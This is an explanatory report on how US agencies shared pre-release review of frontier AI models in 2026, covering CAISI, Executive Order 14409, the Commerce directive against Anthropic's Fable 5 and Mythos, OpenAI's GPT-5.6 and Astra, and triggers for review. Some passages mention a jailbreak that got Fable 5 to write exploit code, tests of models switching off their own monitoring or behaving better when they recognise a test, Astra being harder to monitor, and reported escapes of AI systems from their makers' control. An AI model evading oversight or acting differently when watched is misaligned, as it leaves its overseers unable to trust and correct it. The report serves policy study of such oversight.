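# Dividing the review of frontier AI models among government agencies before release

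## What is reviewed before release, and which agencies have a stake

Pre-deployment review is government examination of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or to outside customers. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The review is hard to assign because these models can do so many different things. A new drug goes to the medicines regulator and a new airliner to the aviation authority, but a single frontier model may be able to find security flaws in a bank's software, advise on growing a virus, and work unsupervised for hours on a company's computers. Several agencies therefore have good reason to examine it, and a government has to decide how they share the work and which of them, if any, can delay the release.

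The United States began seriously considering pre-release review of frontier models in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers can voluntarily show their strongest models to the government before release.

### What a test looks for

Government testers worry mainly that a model could help with cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or act against the wishes of the people operating it.

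To test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers put it on an isolated network with flawed software and see whether it can find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and move from one machine to the next. The results are fairly easy to interpret because an attack either works or fails. Weapons tests are harder to run because testers cannot let an amateur make a pathogen to see whether the model helped. Instead, they ask the model about the steps where amateurs usually get stuck and have specialists grade the answers, or they give volunteers a harmless stand-in task and compare those who had the model with those who did not. Writing good questions requires knowing which steps are hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. To find out whether a model will defy its operators, testers stage a situation, such as an office task in which the model could switch off its own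 monitoring, and watch what it does. A model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real work, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it appears.

Developers frequently give testers versions of their models that the public never sees, with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards make a model refuse some requests without removing its ability to fulfill them, and a determined user may get around them. Testers therefore want to know what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

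### Why governments test at release

Before release, the model runs on machines that the developer controls, and the company can still respond to a bad test result by adding safeguards, narrowing the list of customers, or waiting. What it can do afterwards depends on how it released the model. If it hosts the model, customers only send in requests, and the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces, which in effect are the model) stay on its own servers. The company can then watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download them, copy them and train the safeguards away, and no one can recall the copies. Dangers in a hosted model are therefore easiest to deal with if they are found before release, while finding a danger in published weights after release does little good.

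Release is still an imperfect checkpoint. A thief can steal the weights before release, and a developer's staff may use the model internally for months, during which it could defy its operators and do damage. A developer can also release a model in stages, first to a small approved group and later to everyone, which leaves time to act on what the first users find.

### Four jobs inside one review

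A review system involves four tasks. The first is selecting which models to review, since no government can examine every one that companies and hobbyists release. An evaluator then tests the selected models and reports what they can do, but need not have any power over their release. Next, a decision-maker, which may be an official or a committee, allows the release, attaches conditions to it, delays it or stops it. The last task is enforcement, which means checking that the company followed the decision and having a fine, a court order or some other measure to use if it did not.

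One agency can do more than one of these jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. But the jobs require different people. Testing models well takes engineers or scientists with computing power and time. A decision-maker has to weigh, for example, a hospital's need for a better defensive tool against the help that tool would give attackers, and is politically accountable for the choice. When agencies divide the jobs, one usually acts as lead agency, which receives the file, manages the timetable and is accountable for the result.

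### The testing agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

The United States set up testing first. Its civilian testing office began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). A presidential memorandum on national security later that year gave the institute firmer tasks. According to NIST, these include testing at least two frontier models before deployment within 180 days, and coordinating classified tests for chemical, biological,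 radiological and nuclear dangers with other agencies.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main government contact for testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older partnerships continued under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Meta was the major developer that had not signed. On 24 June the White House was still publicly urging it to do so, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

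CAISI shares this work with other agencies. In November 2024 the institute set up and became chair of the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. They develop test methods together, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a system do harm. This lets experts from different agencies, such as a virologist and a code-breaker, pool their knowledge on the same model. The taskforce has no power over whether a model is released, so it does not settle who makes that decision.

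CAISI, the office at the centre of this network, is small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reported in November 2026. It had also lost two directors since April and had only an acting head. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Trump's 29 September order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". After the order, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name remains more familiar.

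### The agencies and what each can see

Most of the facts in the table come from *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide to the agencies published soon after the June order by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices. The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

| Body | Mission | What it knows | Blind spot |
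|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Measuring what AI models can do; industry's contact for testing | Model evaluation, including cyber and biology; working relations with developers | Tiny budget; cannot compel a company to hand over a model; needs other agencies for weapons secrets |
| National Security Agency, NSA (War) | Signals intelligence; security of classified and military networks | One of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent | Biology and chemistry; everyday civilian uses of a model |
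| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (Homeland Security) | Cyber defence of civilian agencies; guidance for 16 critical-infrastructure sectors | How attacks reach utilities, hospitals and government offices | Weapons science; lost about a third of its staff within a year |
| Treasury | Security of banks and the financial system | What a failure at a bank or payment system would set off | New to frontier AI; its capacity for technical work is unclear |
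| Energy Department and national laboratories | Nuclear weapons, energy, basic science | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; classified facilities; supercomputers | No task under the June order; laboratories are separately run and serve many clients |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (Commerce) | Export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses | Foreign buyers and sensitive technology, until 2026 mainly chips | Harm that a model does inside the country; testing of models |
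| Health and Human Services, including the National Institutes of Health | Public health and medical research | Pathogens, outbreaks, laboratory practice | Software and cyberattack; no task under the June order |
| White House offices | Coordinating agencies and setting the president's policy | The concerns of every agency at once | Few staff and no laboratories; influence shifts as people come and go |

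The White House row covers several offices. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order with only a few dozen staff, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly pushed for its voluntary approach. The order gave no role to the National Security Council, which had often coordinated work on new technologies. In October, Trump added a four-member Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members. Later that month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported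 a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

No body in the table covers every danger, and hiring more people at one of them would only partly fix that. An agency could recruit virologists and hackers for its own test team, but it would have more trouble acquiring the knowledge that specialist agencies gain from their main work. The weapons laboratories know which details of a bomb design matter because they maintain bombs, and NSA knows what foreign hackers can do because it spies on them. Secrecy rules also restrict the sharing of such knowledge. According to Horizon, when CAISI's future was in doubt in mid-2025, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the Energy Department, the military and the intelligence agencies could take over evaluation of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. That would give the evaluations to agencies with the relevant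 expertise, but developers would have to deal with several offices instead of one.

The agencies with the most influence in 2026 gained it because the year's alarm was about hacking. Treasury had done very little on AI policy before the Mythos model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites Politico's list of the officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos: the cyber director, the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce, the head of BIS and several White House aides. Nobody on the list came from the health or energy departments. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expects a comparable shock in biology soon. Many people doubt this, but if Ball is right, a group chosen to deal with cyberattacks will have too few people who understand the problem.

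There is no obvious agency to review the risk that a model will defy its operators. TRAINS lists its subjects as nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, conventional military capabilities "and more", so loss of control is covered only under "and more". The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, may take on some research into controlling AI systems under a separate presidential memorandum of June 2026. After reports in 2026 of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

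### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mostly with cyber defence. Section 3, about a page long, covers pre-release review. Its opening sentence gives 60 days to the three officials in charge, who head the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments. The War secretary acts through NSA's director, and the Homeland Security secretary through CISA's. The three must consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director) and the Commerce secretary (through NIST's director). CAISI, which had been testing models since 2024, is therefore involved only as part of an agency that these officials consult, which led to a dispute over whether CAISI or NSA should do the testing. The Energy Department, Health and Human Services and BIS are not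 named and could take part only as "other agencies, as appropriate".

Clause (a) requires the three leaders to develop and maintain a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a covered frontier model. The director of NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. Treasury and Commerce are not on the list of those to be consulted, so Treasury helps write the test but has no guaranteed say in which models it covers. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or designating a particular model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the clause as giving NSA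 both tasks, and objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it with no outside check.

The threshold measures only cyber skill, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at virology would fall below it. CAISI could still examine that model under its own agreements, but the designation in the order would not apply.

Under clause (b), the same officials must design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. It could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government could work together to choose those partners, the organisations that receive the model ahead of the public. Because the 30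 days come before the trusted-partner stage, which has no fixed length, the time from the government's first access to public release could be much longer. Thirty days is also a maximum with no minimum, so a developer could offer a week. Clause (b) refers only to access for "the Federal Government", without naming the agency that would receive the model or giving criteria for choosing partners. The officials finished the framework in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

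Of the four jobs in a review, section 3 covers selection in some detail and testing in part, but it provides for no decision-maker. If testers find on day 20 that a model can take down a power grid, no official can delay the release under section 3, and the developer has no duty to wait.

The omission is deliberate, since clause (c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A company that stays out faces no penalty, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that it may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being selected as a trusted partner. That risk could be enough to persuade a company that sells heavily to the government to take part.

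The disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves each department's existing legal authority, including export control. Within two weeks of the signing, Lutnick used export control to restrict foreign access to an Anthropic model. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), this effectively created a licensing regime.

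## How the United States reviewed models in 2026

Lutnick's action against Anthropic came ten days after the June order and about two months before officials finished the framework the order called for. The government's role in that summer's releases therefore developed case by case, and the officials who acted were often not the ones the order had put in charge.

### Mythos in the spring

Anthropic itself set the first limits on Mythos. In April it gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a selected group of companies and agencies that used it to repair flaws in their own systems and browsers, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By 22 April the NSA was testing it, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), even though the NSA's parent department, the Pentagon,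 had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label and was still fighting it in July.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was briefing federal agencies on its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. It also invited members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) to be vetted as users. At this stage the companies chose who got access, and government bodies were among the applicants.

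According to Chatham House, officials drafting the June order reportedly cut its access period from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released a new generation of the model in two versions. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

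In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards and unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not rule out narrower jailbreaks.

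### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Lutnick. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) classes it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Chatham House dates the shutdown to 13 June, but Anthropic described it as already under way in a statement dated 12 June.

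Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Glasswing. The researchers had used prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass was real but gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it because the comparison models were publicly available.

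Administration officials gave a different account, saying that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *Exclusive / US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. These concerns call for different remedies. Fable 5 eventually returned with a new filter, which addresses jailbreaking, while Mythos 5 returned with a restricted customer list, which addresses the concern about untrustworthy customers.

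Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval.

A member of the committee asked about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny it, but said that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and was based on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessment was CAISI's job.

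CAISI's role is hard to determine. According to thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball said that the office was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts can be true, since Ball said only "most", but it is unclear whether anyone at CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed the letter.

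Within a week, on 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office sent Lutnick a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The letter called the directive a significant new application of export control that raised questions for the wider American AI industry.

### How the two models came back

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again on 26 June, saying he had determined that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. An annex listed the partners, and Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic could also restore access for its own foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 stayed under the June restrictions. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

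Allied governments also had to wait. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access days later.

By the weekend the administration was reportedly close to restoring Fable 5 as well, but thezvi notes that the NSA and the Pentagon still had to approve. If so, lifting the ban required their approval, although imposing it had not.

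On 30 June Lutnick announced that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks" of both models (the chance that they would reach the wrong hands) and had withdrawn the controls on them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick's announcement withdrew everything in the 12 June letter, although S&P Global describes the outcome as a partial reversal.

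The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. Anthropic maintains that the technique yielded only routine defensive work, so by its own account it was making its product somewhat worse to block something that cheaper models do freely.

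Anthropic also promised to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac's account of Lutnick's letter. Anthropic's own list of commitments is broader. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give chosen government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, lend its engineers to the testers, and supply computing power for government research. The government obtained these commitments in negotiations over a ban, though they cover much of what it asks developers to offer voluntarily in section 3 of the order.

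Companies and officials had also lacked an agreed way to judge when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could obtain it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct.

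### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was ready while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before 12 June and had let the White House preview the model's abilities. On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Tom's Hardware relays a blunter account from unnamed sources, who said Lutnick warned Altman against releasing it publicly without the agencies' prior approval. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's request to stagger the release came from the National Cyber Director's staff and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

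A source told Axios that the stated reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's published results give this some support. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the three versions, roughly matched an early version of Mythos on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below "critical", its internal threshold for the most dangerous cyber abilities.

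On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners. The preview covered all three versions, including Terra, which OpenAI describes as performing about as well as the publicly available GPT-5.5. The restriction therefore also delayed public access to a cheaper model with similar abilities.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners. Quartz reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. In its public post, OpenAI says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Altman's description means officials could turn a customer away, while the post leaves open the possibility that they only received a list.

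OpenAI accepted the limits but objected to them in the same post. It did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step toward a repeatable procedure.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model to the public on 9 July, and it released all three versions broadly that day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). In its account of the final days, Axios reports tests and meetings but no flaw that OpenAI had to fix, so it is hard to judge what the delay achieved.

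Axios' source called the outcome a green light from the administration, but a White House official rejected the term. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

### GPT-6 Astra

Officials had finished the voluntary framework by the time of OpenAI's next major release, Astra, but OpenAI slowed work on the model before they needed to ask. In early August, the company said its internal tests could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's preparedness framework, a set of internal safety rules first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards before work could continue at full speed. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model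 citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a suitably equipped Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers.

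The government reviewed Astra under the voluntary framework. On 2 September, Altman called the review a "productive process" in an interview at a G20 meeting (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The interviewer was Lutnick, who had pressed for approval of the previous model, so Altman's praise is not strong evidence that the process was productive.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes to GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. Both versions block the most advanced cyber abilities.

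OpenAI rated Astra as more dangerous than GPT-5.6, yet Astra seems to have gone through government review more smoothly. One likely reason is that OpenAI had already done what officials asked for in June by notifying them early, releasing the model in stages and withholding the riskiest functions.

Another possible reason is that the review is narrow, since the June order's threshold concerns only hacking. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that OpenAI acknowledged Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. A government review could therefore end with nothing to change while the developer was worried about a different risk.

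Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week, including Google's 3.8 Flash Cyber. If all of these had counted as covered frontier models, government testers would have had to examine four companies' products at about the same time.

### How long each model waited

The table counts days from the start of each restriction or announced delay to the release named in the third column.

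| Model | Who held it back | Length of the wait | Customers with access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Commerce Department, by directive | 14 days, 12 to 26 June, until listed US institutions could return | None |
| Fable 5 | Commerce Department, by directive | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July, until general release | None |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | 13 days, 26 June to 9 July, until general release | About 20 partners |
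| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, under its own safety rules | 27 days, 7 August to 3 September, until release to Daybreak organisations | Not released |

OpenAI imposed the longest of these waits on itself. But the figure for GPT-5.6 understates the government's involvement, because the company and the administration began discussing the release before 12 June, at least four weeks before the public got the model.

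Lutnick's Commerce Department was central to both interventions in June, although the June order had given it only a consultative role. The department issued the directive to Anthropic, its testing office examined GPT-5.6, and Lutnick dealt personally with Altman. Commerce had the power to restrict exports and an existing arrangement for testing models, and in an improvised process these mattered more than the roles assigned by the order.

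### Licensing or cooperation?

Observers disagree about what this amounted to. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress argues in detail that no single step created a licensing regime, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

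The argument depends on an implied threat. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best models off the market. Altman called the change "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The think tank accepts that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos, but it objects to the president having so much discretion without published rules or clear authority from Congress.

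The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but Ball, a former adviser to the administration, reached a similar view. thezvi sums up the arrangement as an improvised and involuntary system of preapproval. Ball also thinks the security problems behind it are real and that blaming the people who pointed them out is a mistake.

The White House official gave the opposing view, that developers cooperated by choice while the government worked out its rules. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own restraint as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, pointed to how quickly officials had dealt with Anthropic, and even Anthropic called the result a constructive resolution. Officials also had a real emergency to respond to. Anthropic had judged the April version of Mythos too risky for general release, and it says that Mythos 5 can find and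 exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic was under an actual licence requirement. It was narrower than a licence to release a model at home, because it applied to foreigners. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. But when Mythos 5 returned, it went to American institutions on a list that Lutnick controlled. The White House official's claim that release decisions rest entirely with the companies is not true of those weeks. Even on 30 June, with the controls lifted, Anthropic said that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5.

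GPT-5.6 is harder to classify because no legal order applied to it. The classification depends on what would have happened if OpenAI had refused to cooperate, which we can't observe because it agreed. The reports that Lutnick warned Altman come from unnamed sources. Kessler's testimony is better evidence because it is on the record and comes from the official whose bureau enforces export controls. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. Kessler said this after GPT-5.6 was out, but OpenAI had seen those tools used in June and could draw the same conclusion. Its cooperation was legally voluntary, but the government had given it reason to expect serious consequences if it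 refused.

Astra's release is consistent with either reading. The model passed its review without changes, so its release does not show whether OpenAI could have ignored an unfavourable result. OpenAI's own rules had already delayed Astra for longer than the government had held GPT-5.6.

The administration was willing to approve models quickly, even without settled criteria. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both on general release by 9 July, about a month before officials finished the framework. According to thezvi's summary, Ball had expected the White House to refuse models by default until it had rules, while thezvi had expected it to let them through after some delay.

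In other respects, the process fell short of licensing. An ordinary licensing system tells applicants what they must show and lets them contest a refusal, but Anthropic received a letter on a Friday evening with no specific finding to answer. Chatham House argues that such unpredictability deters investors and weakens cooperation with allies, who lost access along with everyone else. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to all.

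Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and based on technical facts. OpenAI makes a more modest request, for a repeatable procedure. Both companies are objecting to how officials used their power in June.

A developer's refusal would show more about whether the system is voluntary than another successful review would. If a developer released a model with Mythos-level abilities against the government's wishes and Commerce did nothing, the White House would be right to call the system voluntary. If Commerce responded with another is-informed letter, the June order's promise of a voluntary system would mean very little.

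## Which models enter review, and which agency receives them

Fable 5 came under government restriction in June 2026 because of a report by Amazon researchers, and GPT-5.6 did because OpenAI had told the White House about it. A standing review system can't depend on chance events like these. It needs a trigger, meaning a fact about a model, its developer or its use that starts a review, and a routing rule to determine which agency receives the file.

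### Training compute as the trigger

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide which models a law covers. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so no one has to test a model to learn whether the law applies. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning as well as the initial training, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

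Training compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) wrote that they knew of no research showing that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

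Stronger evidence came in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits better algorithms for this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). His figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN noted on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so these models would fall below a 10²⁶ threshold even on California's broad count.

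"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and in the same thread Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable may have used more than 10²⁶. If so, the threshold would have covered the two models that Commerce restricted in June but not other leading Claude models. A regulator would need the developer's own figures to check this, because outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to a company co-founder quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

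Lowering the threshold would bring in the efficient models and many others. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either handle large numbers of models or keep raising the threshold, but raising it lets more of the efficient models escape review.

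Counting operations is also getting harder. When the EU drafted its act, initial training accounted for 90 to 99% of the operations, according to Epoch AI. Developers now also use a lot of compute for later training stages and for generating artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the compute behind that data should count, whether a failed run restarted from a saved copy counts twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Each question has several defensible answers, and a developer near the threshold has reason to prefer the one that keeps its model below it.

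In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, pretraining loss, for limits that laboratories would set themselves. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Pretraining loss would be a poor trigger for review by itself, because those later stages can make a model much more capable without changing it. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Differences in test set-up make the exact scores uncertain.

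*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) proposes a more limited use of compute, as a first filter that leads to notification and then to tests. Compute can still be an easy first filter for the largest training runs, but after Kaplan's disclosure, it shouldn't be the only one.

### Capability, developer and intended use

A capability trigger measures what the government is worried about, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking. But someone must first test a model to find out whether it qualifies for review. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" or set a deadline for answering a developer who asks about a model, and that officials share results only "as appropriate". A company planning a release therefore can't know what threshold its model may cross. A capability trigger also misses dangers that the test does not measure, and abilities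 that appear only when users connect the model to better tools.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate developers, and would select them by their yearly spending on AI research or on compute. A government can apply this test before a model exists, and the rules would cover everything the company does, including how it handles trade secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill takes this approach and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. SB 53 combines the two approaches by applying most of its duties only to companies that pass the compute threshold and have revenue above $500 million.

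A trigger based on the developer can miss a small company with a strong model. Such a company could inexpensively improve a model whose weights are already public. A spending threshold also doesn't separate a large company's important releases from its minor ones. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's system for years.

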